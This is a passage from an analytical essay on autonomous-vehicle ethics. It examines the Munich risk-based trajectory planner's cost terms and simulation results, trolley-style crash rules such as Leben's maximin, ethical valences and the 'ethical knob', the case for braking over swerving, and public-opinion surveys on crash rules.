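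Geisslinger and colleagues leave the value of the limit to public debate, with the present safety of human drivers as a first indication. Whoever sets it should check how the risk accumulates, because a limit that sounds very strict for one manoeuvre may be much less strict for a fleet. An hour contains 1,800 two-second stretches. If an AV drove at the one-in-ten-million limit for the whole hour, and the risks in those stretches were independent, a road user who faced that risk throughout would have about a 1.8-in-10,000 chance of serious injury, or one such injury in roughly 5,600 hours.

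### Four principles in one cost function

In the third step, the risk part of the cost function combines four principles. In the version in Geisslinger's thesis, with $n$ road users, it is

$$J_{Risk} = w_BJ_B + w_EJ_E + w_MJ_M - \frac{w_B}{n}J_R$$

where

$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i,\quad J_E=\frac{\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|}{n(n-1)/2},\quad J_M=\big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma},\quad J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i$$

The total-risk cost $J_B$, which the researchers call the Bayes principle, is the mean risk across the $n$ road users. Minimising it is the utilitarian choice because it gives everyone's risk equal weight. Dividing by $n$ does not affect which of two candidates has the lower total risk at a given moment, but it changes how risk trades off against time. Suppose a pass adds 0.003 to the cyclist's risk. $J_B$ rises by 0.001 with three road users in view, but by only 0.0001 with thirty, even if the other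 27 are in no danger. The same danger to the cyclist would then count a tenth as much against the passenger's delay on a busy street. The team normalised the costs so that their range would not depend on how many people are around, and the limit on acceptable risk offers some protection, but the effect still seems undesirable.

The equality cost $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two road users. On the bend, the close and wide passes do the same total harm, but $J_E$ is 80 for the close pass and 10 for the wide one, so any positive weight on equality favours the wide pass.

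The maximin cost $J_M$ depends only on the worst injury that anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability. A crash with a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as an equally harmful one that is almost certain. The exponent $\gamma$, which is at least 1, shrinks this cost to compensate for harm scores usually being far larger than risks. Harm depends on speed and not on distance, so the term mostly rewards slowing down and hardly changes when the cyclist is given more room.

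The responsibility cost $J_R$ gives less weight to a person's risk if that person helped create the danger. Each person's responsibility, $r_i$, ranges from 0 (none) up to, but not including, 1. To check whether someone has broken a rule, the planner computes the area that person could lawfully reach in the next few moments. If a possible collision lies outside that area, the person bears responsibility for it. A driver who could have avoided it also bears some responsibility, as in a rear-end collision. Motor vehicle drivers always bear a small amount because of the danger their vehicles pose.

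The researchers hope this will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of AVs just because they know the cars will stop. They give no values for $r_i$ and accept that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from someone running for their life.

Two copies of the preprint omit the division by $n$, the number of road users, in the last term and subtract $w_BJ_R$ itself. One of them also misprints $J_R$ as $J_B$, although the text makes the meaning clear. With three road users and a cyclist who is half responsible, the two terms together multiply her risk by $w_B(1/3-1/2)$. That number is negative, so the AV could lower this part of its score by putting her in more danger, which Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner must never do. In his thesis, Geisslinger points out this problem and fixes it by dividing by $n$, which makes the multiplier $w_B(1-r_i)/n$ and keeps it positive.

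### How much risk equality is worth

Equality and total risk often pull in different directions. The invented case below leaves out the maximin and responsibility terms.

| Option | AV | Cyclist | Oncoming car | Mean risk | Inequality cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |

Option A scores $0.004w_B+0.006w_E$ and option B scores $0.005w_B$, where lower is better. B therefore scores better only if the equality weight $w_E$ is more than one sixth of the total-risk weight $w_B$. B halves the cyclist's risk, but it makes the risk to each car five times as large and raises the total by a quarter. It is still defensible, because under A the cyclist carries ten times as much risk as either car, although she poses the least danger to others.

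The formula can also favour options that are much harder to defend. Suppose option C gives all three road users a risk of 0.010. The cyclist is no safer than under A, and the other two face ten times the risk. Yet C has no inequality, so it beats A if the equality weight is larger than the total-risk weight. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. A principle that values equality for its own sake treats making some people worse off as an improvement in one respect, even when nobody gains.

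When only one person is safer than the rest, a smaller equality weight is enough for the formula to favor raising that person's risk, even if nobody else benefits. Suppose the AV and the cyclist both face a risk of 0.010 and the oncoming car faces 0.001. Raising the car's risk to 0.010 adds 0.003 to the mean and lowers the inequality cost by 0.006, so the formula favors it whenever the equality weight is more than half the total-risk weight. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations, so their equality weight was above this threshold. For his thesis, Geisslinger used the averages from an online survey, 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. With those weights, the planner would choose B over A but would not raise the oncoming car's risk without making anyone else safer.

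The responsibility term could reverse the choice of B. If the planner assigns the cyclist half the responsibility, it chooses B only when the equality weight is more than about 0.31 of the total-risk weight. The survey weights give a ratio of 0.23, so the planner would return to A and leave her with twice the risk. The choice then depends on the value of $r_i$, which nobody has yet worked out how to set.

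In practice, a planner seldom has such a free choice. Slowing down near a cyclist usually makes everybody safer, and a trajectory that endangered someone for no benefit would often be slower or less comfortable too. Geisslinger also accepts that equality alone gives absurd results. In one of his examples, a planner following only that principle would choose the greatest possible harm to two people, with certainty, over a 10% chance of a slight injury to one of them. He includes equality only alongside the other principles.

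The planner could protect the cyclist without this problem by adding up the squares of the risks. Large risks would then count disproportionately, but raising anybody's risk would always raise the total. The planner would choose B over A and never C over A. Philosophers call this kind of view prioritarianism, because it gives priority to people who are badly off without valuing equality itself. Designers would still have to decide how much extra weight large risks deserve.

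In the real planner, the AV's combined risk includes possible collisions with every road user it detects, but each other road user's risk includes only a collision with the AV. Using the combined risk in the equality cost would make the AV look worse off than it is. The planner therefore compares the separate risks in each pairing of the AV with another road user, so a cyclist and an oncoming car produce four values instead of three. It does not include the risk that the cyclist and the car pose to each other.

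### What 2,000 simulations showed

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the AV's own risk, and a standard one that didn't consider risk. The 100 highest risks to the AV were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the 100 highest risks to vulnerable road users were clearly lower under the ethical one.

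In his thesis, Geisslinger repeated the experiment with the survey weights and tested each principle alone. The table shows the total harm scores from all simulated crashes. Vulnerable road users are also counted in "everyone else".

| Planner | AV | Everyone else | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
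| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner cut total harm by almost half, because avoiding a crash protects both sides. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users from 3.41 to 1.50 and raised harm to the AV by 0.51. Harm to people in other vehicles (the difference between the middle two columns) rose from 3.16 to 4.23. So protecting cyclists and pedestrians better shifted some harm to the AV's passengers and some to other motorists.

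The combined planner compares less favorably with the total-risk planner in the first row. Adding equality and maximin reduced harm to vulnerable road users by only 0.08 and increased total harm by 0.31. Equality alone reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 0.69 but increased harm to people in vehicles by about 6 points. Maximin alone did nearly as badly as ignoring risk. It caused more than three times as much harm to vulnerable road users as the total-risk planner, although it is meant to protect whoever is worst off.

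These numbers should be treated with caution, partly because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react. A car might drive slowly into the back of an AV that had stopped in front of it. This also meant that only the AV could avoid a collision, so the researchers couldn't test the responsibility principle. Many of the hand-made scenarios are deliberately hard, and winning entries in a 2023 CommonRoad competition solved between 36% and 50% of the scenarios. The AV could also hit walls and other fixed objects, which helps explain its high harm scores. There were few crashes, so a difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance.

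The tests of the risk limit show how much the fixed traffic affects the results. With the survey weights, a limit of one in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but harm rose to 12.73 when the limit was ten times stricter. Geisslinger's explanation is that driving slowly or stopping can cause crashes when nobody else brakes. Such crashes would presumably be less common in real traffic, but the team had tested the planner only in simulation when TUM, the Technical University of Munich, announced it.

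In most scenarios, the selfish and ethical planners drove so similarly that the difference was hard to see. In some, though, the principles of total risk, equality and maximin led to positions more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. The choice between principles probably matters little in most driving but a lot in a few manoeuvres, which a regulator could identify and examine.

### Whether the principles belong together

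In the same journal, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise the objection in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*: the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and the principles directly oppose each other in certain situations.

The first complaint applies well to the maximin term. Rawls argued for maximin by imagining people choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", with no idea how likely they were to end up rich or poor. Ignoring probabilities makes some sense in that situation, but the planner has just estimated the probability of every collision, and the maximin term discards those estimates. The simulations suggest that this does real damage when the term is used alone.

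The second complaint has a history in medical ethics, which Kirchmair and Paulo draw on. They cite Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook gives doctors a short list of principles such as justice and respect for autonomy, and a book by Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser, who criticised that approach. Gert and Clouser worried that a list taken from rival moral theories gives no guidance when its items conflict. A weighted sum always produces a number, but the theories behind it don't explain why equality should get a weight of 0.12, and a strict utilitarian would give it zero.

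The planner's developers do not seem to have published a direct reply, but Geisslinger's thesis contains a partial answer. He argues that any single principle gives bad results in some cases. Minimizing total risk, for example, favors giving one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm over giving two people a 50% chance each of a harm 0.6 times as great. Combining the principles limits such results. He describes the planner as an engineer's improvement on existing methods, not a complete ethical theory, and reports that for about four in five survey participants, some weighted sum of the three principles fitted all their answers.

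I find this a reasonable defence against the charge of incoherence, since people do weigh total harm against fairness without being confused. But it doesn't establish the right weights, and the harm totals give little reason to think this mixture protects cyclists better than total risk alone. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that different countries, cultures or even individuals might choose different weights. If the passenger chooses, the difficulty from the merge returns, because the person who gains time decides how much the cyclist's danger counts.

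Kirchmair and Paulo have since written a book on moral dilemmas and self-driving cars. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, they argue that the public has to decide whom the cars should save.

### Risk from other people's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues instead criticize the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the AV's point of view. They argue that two road users in the same encounter can face different risks because one may suffer worse injuries, as when the front of one car hits another car's door, or because one may be better able to predict the other's movements. For example, an AV overtaking through a driver's blind spot may know where the driver is going, while the driver doesn't know the AV is there.

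Critics say that the Munich planner doesn't account for differences in how badly road users are injured or in what they can predict. The claim about injuries is too strong, since the planner's harm model gives a cyclist and a car very different scores for the same crash. The point about prediction is new. The planner uses its own forecast of the other driver but doesn't account for what that driver can forecast about the AV.

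Their planner calculates two risk costs. The egoistic cost $J_e$ counts the AV's risk from each of the $N$ other road users, and the altruistic cost $J_a$ counts their risk from the AV:

$$J_e=\frac{w}{N}\sum_t\sum_{o=1}^{N}\delta_t R_t^{AV\leftarrow o},\qquad J_a=\frac{w}{N}\sum_t\sum_{o=1}^{N}\delta_t R_t^{o\leftarrow AV},\qquad J_c=\frac{J_e+J_a}{2}$$

Here $\delta_t$ sets how much each future moment counts, and $w$ sets the weight of risk relative to staying on course at the target speed. The collective cost $J_c$ gives both sides equal weight, like a social value orientation of 45 degrees applied to risk. It is essentially the total-risk principle plus an estimate of what other people can see, and it has no equality term.

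The researchers simulated 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 at merges and 65 on a US highway. As in the Munich tests, the other vehicles did not react. The researchers ran each scenario once with the egoistic planner and three times each with the altruistic and collective planners. Those three runs assumed that other road users were slightly, moderately or very uncertain about the AV's movements.

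Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the AV's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut that of each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. These are changes in the planner's risk estimates, not in crashes or injuries. Four fifths of the scenarios were T-junctions, so the averages mostly describe cars turning at them. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic AV turned left before an approaching car reached the junction, while the collective AV stopped and let the car pass.

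Considering other people's points of view didn't always make the AV more cautious. In a merging scenario, when other drivers could predict it well, the collective AV sped up and took a narrow gap between the first two cars. When other drivers were less certain what it would do, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind the second car. Considerate drivers behave similarly, and this approach could help an AV merge without forcing its way in or waiting indefinitely.

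However, this behaviour depends on an accurate estimate of how well other drivers can predict the AV. The researchers set these levels by hand because models for estimating them are still at an early stage, and they gave every other driver in a scenario the same level. An AV that wrongly treated a distracted driver as having seen it might squeeze into a gap it should leave open.

### Why the altruistic car did worst

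The purely altruistic planner had the highest collective risk cost of the three. This is partly due to how the cost is defined, since half of it is the AV's own risk, which the altruistic planner ignored. The collective planner, by contrast, minimised the same quantity that the researchers used to evaluate it.

The altruistic planner's more surprising failure is that, across all the scenarios, it did not consistently make other people much safer than the collective planner did. It did bring their risk to the lowest level at T-junctions. Because it gave no weight to the AV's own risk, it would accept a large increase in that risk for a tiny reduction in someone else's.

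The merges show how this can happen. When other drivers could predict the AV well, their risk looked small, so the altruistic AV had little reason to keep its distance. On average it came within 7.8 metres of the nearest vehicle, compared with 9.3 metres for the egoistic AV, and it travelled farther in the same time. The AV's predictions of the other drivers were still uncertain, but only its own risk cost included that uncertainty, and the altruistic planner ignored that cost. Avoiding a crash to protect the AV usually protects the other driver too, so ignoring the AV's own safety removes a useful reason for caution.

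Altruism may also be unfair to the people inside the AV. They chose to travel by car, which gives them some duty to accept risk for people outside, but that seems a poor reason to give their own safety no weight. The collective planner increases their risk much less. In survey work by Krügel, participants were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users, so passengers might accept an increase of this size if they were told about it.

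### What a risk planner can justify

These planners are real progress on how to weigh people, because a developer has to write down how much each person's safety counts, and a regulator can then read and dispute the weights. So far, the evidence for counting everyone's risk equally and setting a limit on it is stronger than the evidence for any particular weight for equality or responsibility. None of the experiments determines how much extra risk to a cyclist is acceptable to save a passenger five minutes.

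Risk planners provide less guidance on which human conduct to copy, beyond using the safety of human drivers as a benchmark. They produce an answer when rules conflict or every option is bad, but the quality of that answer depends on the estimates used. If the sensors miss a road worker, the formulas leave out the risk to that worker, so a risk planner could have driven into the closed lanes on Route 101 as Waymo's cars did.

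To justify the planner's choice, a developer could show the cyclist her estimated risk under each option and the weights used to choose between them. She may accept a small risk that everyone shares in order to get around. She has more reason to object if the planner gives her safety less weight because it classifies her as responsible, based on two seconds of sensor data and a factor nobody has agreed on.

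## Choosing between unavoidable harms

Sometimes every path open to an AV is likely to hurt someone badly. The duty-of-care principles described earlier cover one such case, in which the AV brakes but still hits a pedestrian because it could avoid them only by steering into an oncoming car. Other writers have proposed rules for a wider range of crashes, and most start from the trolley problem.

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. A trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can stay on the track and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think the driver may steer, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, although the numbers are the same. Foot argued that the driver will kill somebody either way, so he may choose to kill fewer people. The surgeon would be killing one person instead of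 letting five die, and the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to help.

Jason Millar adapted the idea to AVs in 2014 with the tunnel problem. A car is approaching a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child falls at the entrance. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger. Millar asked both what the car should do and who should decide, since an engineer would otherwise determine in advance whether the passenger lives.

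### One crash, three methods

Suppose an AV with one passenger is driving down a city street when four pedestrians stumble out from behind a parked car. If it brakes in its lane, it still hits them, and each pedestrian has a 5% chance of surviving while the passenger has a 99% chance. If it swerves into a wall, each pedestrian has a 99% chance of surviving and the passenger has a 1% chance. The case and its numbers come from Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017).

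Casualty minimisation adds up everyone's chance of dying and picks the action $a$ with the lowest total. If $p_i(a)$ is person $i$'s chance of surviving, the car solves

$$\min_a \sum_i \big(1-p_i(a)\big)$$

Braking gives 3.81 expected deaths and swerving gives 1.03, so the car swerves.

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed an alternative in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). He asks what self-interested people would agree to if they didn't know which of the five they would be, and assumes, with Rawls, that they would use maximin:

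$$\max_a \min_i\, p_i(a)$$

The lowest chance of survival is 5% if the car brakes and 1% if it swerves, so the car brakes and hits the pedestrians. If two actions tie on the lowest chance, the algorithm compares the next lowest, and it chooses at random if all the chances tie. Leben's version of maximin depends entirely on probability, whereas the maximin cost in the Munich risk planner ignores it.

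It also does not account for how many people are at risk. The car would still brake if there were forty pedestrians, but it would swerve if the 5% and 1% risks were swapped. No crash model can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities, so an estimation error could determine who dies.

Leben's appeal to self-interest is doubtful too. Somebody equally likely to be any of the five has about a 76% chance of dying if the car brakes and a 21% chance if it swerves, so a self-interested person would surely choose the swerve. The economist John Harsanyi objected to Rawls in a similar way. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben replies that any rule gives some counterintuitive results if a car follows it consistently, and that maximin looks better to people who take the veil of ignorance seriously. The first point is true, but it could be used to defend casualty minimisation equally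 well.

Both methods can penalise people for protecting themselves. If an AV must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one wears a helmet, minimising harm means hitting the one with the helmet. Such crashes are probably too rare to change what riders wear, but the rider who took precautions would still have a fair complaint.

### Valences and moral profiles

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed Ethical Valence Theory as a compromise between moral theory and public acceptability. Every road user has a claim not to be harmed, which grows with the injury that person would suffer. Each also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that kind of person. A moral profile then determines how the car balances its passengers against everyone else. The researchers describe two:

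- Risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest valence, unless this puts the AV's passengers at severe risk.
- Threshold egoism protects the passengers, unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

As in the Munich planner, harm depends on how much a collision changes a person's velocity. The car multiplies that change by a factor for the person's vulnerability and averages the result over the outcomes an action might produce. A risk counts as severe if the change in speed exceeds a set limit, about 25 km/h for a pedestrian and 28 km/h for people in a frontal vehicle crash. Survival chances as low as 5% and 1% imply impacts well above both limits.

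Evans and colleagues' sample ranking uses age and type of road user, and puts an adult pedestrian just above an adult passenger. If everyone in the crash is an adult, the altruistic profile favors protecting the pedestrians, but hitting the wall would put the passenger at severe risk, so the car brakes. The egoistic profile favors protecting the passenger, but hitting the pedestrians would put people who rank higher at severe risk, so the car swerves.

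| Method | Choice | A change that would reverse it | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty minimisation | Swerve | One pedestrian instead of four | Number of people, each one's chance of dying |
| Leben's algorithm | Brake | Swapping the 5% and the 1% | Each person's chance of surviving |
| Risk-averse altruism | Brake | A wall impact below the severe limit | Impact speeds, injury limits, ranking of people |
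| Threshold egoism | Swerve | A child as the passenger | Impact speeds, injury limits, ranking of people |

The altruistic car hits the pedestrians and the egoistic car sacrifices its passenger. This reversal also occurs in the researchers' own example, a simulated car that must hit another vehicle, a pedestrian or a wall. At 54 km/h the car hit the pedestrian under the altruistic profile and the wall under the egoistic one. At 27 km/h the outcomes were swapped. A passenger who picked threshold egoism because of its name would therefore get a car that hits a pedestrian at 20 km/h to spare him a collision that would probably not seriously injure him, but drives him into the wall at 51 km/h.

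Each profile makes some sense by itself, since people may accept a bruise, but not death, to protect a stranger. The problem is the sharp limit. Once the risk to one side becomes severe, the car minimises that side's harm and largely stops considering the other. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme option and that many compromises are possible.

The ranking is harder to defend. In the sample, a child passenger outranks adult pedestrians, so the egoistic car would brake if its passenger were replaced with a child. Germany's ethics commission forbids distinctions by personal features such as age. If designers follow this rule, the valences may distinguish little more than categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian".

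A later chapter, *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), turned valences into weights. In one version, the car multiplies each person's expected harm by a weight and minimises the sum. When harm was measured as the chance of death, the car would brake only if the passenger counted for more than 3.8 pedestrians. In another version, which draws on Rawls, the car must obey the traffic code and may not endanger uninvolved people, for example by mounting the pavement. Within those limits, it minimises the largest expected harm while trying to keep everyone else's below a danger threshold. The chapter concludes that coding any of these rules is less of a problem than choosing one and justifying it to society.

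### Letting the passenger decide

One way to avoid choosing a rule for everybody is to let passengers choose their own. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a dial that runs from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. In the continuous version, a setting $x$ between 0 and 1 is the weight on the passenger's life, and $1-x$ is the weight on anyone else's. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of death and the number of people at risk, then takes the option with the lower result. In the crash above, it compares

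$$x \times 0.99 \times 1 \quad\text{(swerve)}\qquad\text{with}\qquad (1-x)\times 0.95\times 4 \quad\text{(brake)}$$

and swerves unless $x$ is above about 0.79. More moderate settings matter when the numbers are closer. At 0.6, the car would accept a 70% chance of killing one pedestrian to avoid a 50% chance of killing its one passenger.

The argument for the knob is mainly legal. A human driver who stays on course to save their own life may be able to plead necessity. Courts may refuse this defence to a programmer, who is in no danger, and Contissa and colleagues think no jurisdiction would excuse a programmer who chose in advance to kill many people instead of one. The knob gives the choice to the passenger, whose own life is at stake. Contissa and colleagues accept that the passenger might still owe compensation and would probably pay more for insurance with an egoistic setting.

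The defence may well not cover the passenger, however. Contissa and colleagues themselves say that necessity requires a present danger and a proportionate response. A passenger who turns the knob at home is not yet in danger, and killing four people to save one is hard to call proportionate.

The moral objection to letting passengers choose their car's ethics setting is that pedestrians bear much of the risk but have no say in the choice. A higher insurance premium makes the passenger pay something for that risk, but the pedestrians still haven't consented to it. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2016 that personal settings would leave society as a whole worse off, and that one mandatory setting that minimises harm is in everyone's considered interest. Each passenger is safer with an egoistic setting whatever others choose, but nearly every passenger is sometimes a pedestrian, and is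 then at risk from everyone else's egoistic cars.

The knob does not remove the need for a common rule either, because its setting has no effect when only people outside the car are at risk. In those cases, Contissa and colleagues have the car minimise deaths.

### Whether such cases matter

All these methods need numbers that a real car may not have, and several critics conclude that the dilemmas behind them are irrelevant to AV design. Himmelreich argues that a car slow enough to make a considered choice can usually stop, while a car going too fast to stop probably can't control where it ends up. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids share Goodall's complaint that the outcomes in these dilemmas are certain, and add that reasoning about risk is a different task from choosing between known outcomes. They also point out that trolley cases leave out who caused the danger and what a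 manufacturer owes its passengers. According to Hölzer, current systems can't reliably detect someone's age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people present.

A rule can have different effects when the AV is unsure what it has detected. If four shapes in the road might be people, casualty minimisation would drive the passenger into the wall once the car was about 26% sure that they were. At 30%, a car with accurate confidence estimates would be wrong seven times in ten, and nearly every one of those mistakes would kill the passenger without saving anyone. This policy still minimises expected deaths, but few people who endorse "save the greater number" have it in mind.

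*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends the use of trolley cases even if no AV will ever face one. Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which helps explain how real gases behave although no real gas is ideal. In his view, trolley cases show which features of an act matter morally. Engineers can't maximise expected value until someone has settled what is valuable, and that question is the same whether or not outcomes are certain.

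Keeling's best example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the AV brakes, the motorcyclist hits and kills the crowd. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it kills him but saves the crowd. A car that only minimised harm would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is surely permissible, so something besides the amount of harm must matter, presumably the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

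This argument works well against the view that an AV's only goal should be to reduce harm. The comparison with gases is weaker, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, while no comparable measure exists for how far a moral principle carries over from certainty to risk. The difference between doing and allowing harm is also less clear for software. Contissa and colleagues argue that a programmer who decides in advance that a car will stay on course has chosen that outcome just as much as one who decides that it will swerve.

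Keeling and the critics of trolley cases disagree less than they seem to. The critics are right that a designer can't derive a crash policy from a trolley case, but Keeling claims only that the cases help to test one. Even if a designer refuses to consider them, the car will still respond in some way when a group steps into its path, in practice usually by braking.

### Redirecting the car or braking

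In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Paulo and Kirchmair (2025) defend redirecting a vehicle to reduce harm. As Hölzer presents their argument, an AV may swerve to save a larger group, but nobody may use a person as a means of saving others. For example, they would forbid steering a small AV with one passenger into the path of an empty self-driving car whose brakes have failed, even if that were the only way to stop it from hitting five pedestrians. They also want cars to ignore personal characteristics, respect traffic rules and limit deliberate killing as far as possible, with risk reduction as the overarching principle.

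Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz but wrote his reply as a doctoral candidate, argues that these commitments lead to braking. A car that swerves has to account for people in the next lane, including any it hasn't detected. If it leaves the road, it also has to judge the surface, the obstacles and the chance of rolling over. Braking adds fewer unknowns. He also notes Paulo and Kirchmair's admission that philosophers have not widely accepted any explanation of why redirecting is allowed and sacrificing is not. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley problem famous, eventually gave up the view that a bystander may turn the trolley.

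That last point helps him less than it appears to. Thomson changed her mind about a bystander, who by doing nothing would let five people die rather than kill them. An AV heading for pedestrians is more like the trolley's driver, because the car itself will kill people whichever way it goes.

The argument from uncertainty is much better, and simple physics supports it. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² over nine metres hits at about 25 km/h, with a quarter of its original energy. Tyres also have limited grip, so the more a car uses to turn, the less it has left for braking. The opening example obscures the benefit of braking because it gives pedestrians only a 5% chance of survival after the car has braked. If braking raised their chance of survival to 95%, it would cause about 0.21 expected deaths, compared with 1.03 for hitting the wall, so minimising casualties would also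 mean braking.

Braking also does well in a case from Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020). A bus drifts into the AV's lane on a bridge. The AV can veer off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can try to get past, but both vehicles will crash severely unless the bus corrects its course, which is unlikely. Or it can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash. Braking in the lane leads to the moderate crash and reduces its force.

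Hölzer finds a similar approach in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. By his account, the car may swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users, doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

### When braking moves the harm

These conditions all restrict swerving, but braking can endanger people too. Suppose an AV detects something in the road that has a 3% chance of being a child, and hitting a child at that speed would be fatal half the time, so driving on carries a 1.5% chance of a death. If a motorcyclist is following closely and hard braking has a 2% chance of killing her, braking is more likely to cause a death than driving on. The AV might brake gently or move into an empty lane, but to choose between these options it has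 to compare the same uncertain risks that a default was supposed to make it unnecessary to compare. In the Munich simulations, too, some cars that slowed or stopped were hit by traffic that couldn't react.

Braking also affects some groups more than others. In both the tunnel problem and the crash with four pedestrians, it protects the passenger and leaves the people in the road in danger, as an egoistic knob would. Hölzer himself warns that a fall in total crashes can hide a shift of risk from vehicle occupants to vulnerable road users. A manufacturer that programs every car to stay in its lane knows beforehand who will usually be in front of the car, although Paulo and Kirchmair describe not swerving as letting "fate" take its course.

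Hölzer adds that trolley-like dilemmas would mostly arise because someone broke the law, and that it seems wrong to weigh law-abiding people's lives against the lives of those who caused the danger. This argument is persuasive when the car would have to swerve into an uninvolved cyclist, but much less so when a small child has run into the road or when the car's own brakes have failed, a case for which the default gives no guidance.

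The UN condition can be read in two ways. If a swerve must be at least as safe as not swerving for the occupants and, separately, for everyone else, a car may not break its passenger's wrist to save four pedestrians. If regulators add the two groups' safety together, the car may kill its passenger to save them. Hölzer doesn't say which reading he prefers. Choosing between them means deciding, as in the tunnel problem, whether a car may sacrifice its passenger to save others.

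Braking is still a sensible first response because it usually reduces harm to everyone and requires the least information. The case for it is also strong when a swerve would hit someone uninvolved. The duty-of-care principles, Evans and colleagues' Rawlsian version and the UN conditions all rule out that swerve, for somewhat different reasons. When the next lane is clearly empty, a rigid rule of braking without swerving would kill people for no benefit, and the UN conditions rightly allow the car to use the lane. The main disagreement is about cases in which a swerve would endanger only the passenger. In those cases, uncertainty favours braking but doesn't settle how much more danger the pedestrians should bear.

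Crash rules specify unusually directly how to weigh people, but they conflict, and the reasoning behind them doesn't determine which to adopt. They also don't specify which everyday human conduct to copy. They are meant for rare cases in which the car is least likely to have the survival chances, head counts and rankings that most of the rules require. Braking is the easiest response to justify to the people it harms, since the company can say that the car braked and didn't steer at anybody. If four pedestrians died, their families might still ask why the car didn't steer into a wall instead. The company could justifiably answer that the car wasn't certain enough only if that was true.

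## Using public moral judgments

Moral theory hasn't settled whether a car may sacrifice its passenger to save pedestrians, and Paulo and Kirchmair's book leaves such decisions to the public. To follow that advice, engineers need to turn opinions into numbers that a planner can use. Researchers usually start by showing people pairs of outcomes and asking which is better. From the answers, they estimate how much each feature of an outcome matters, such as the number of deaths. They then combine the estimates for many people into one set of weights, which the car applies to cases that weren't in the survey.

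### Approving of a car and refusing to buy it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys with about 1,900 US residents in total for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015; published in *Science* in 2016). In one survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

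Participants were much less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect them even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. This is a social dilemma, because people want everyone else's car to minimise deaths and their own to protect them.

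Average support for a law requiring all AVs to minimise deaths stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. The median likelihood of considering an AV fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation could delay a safer technology and so cause more deaths than it prevents. For example, if AVs would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the crash rule another five, delaying AVs by two days would cancel out a year of the rule's benefit.

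The surveys are good evidence that people approve of one crash rule but want a different one for themselves, and weak evidence of how much this would slow adoption. In 2015, participants earned 25 cents for answering questions about a car that nobody could buy at the time. Robotaxi passengers also buy a ride rather than a car, and may never learn which crash rule the company uses.

### The Moral Machine

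In June 2016, researchers at MIT opened the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judged crashes involving a self-driving car. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by over 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories.

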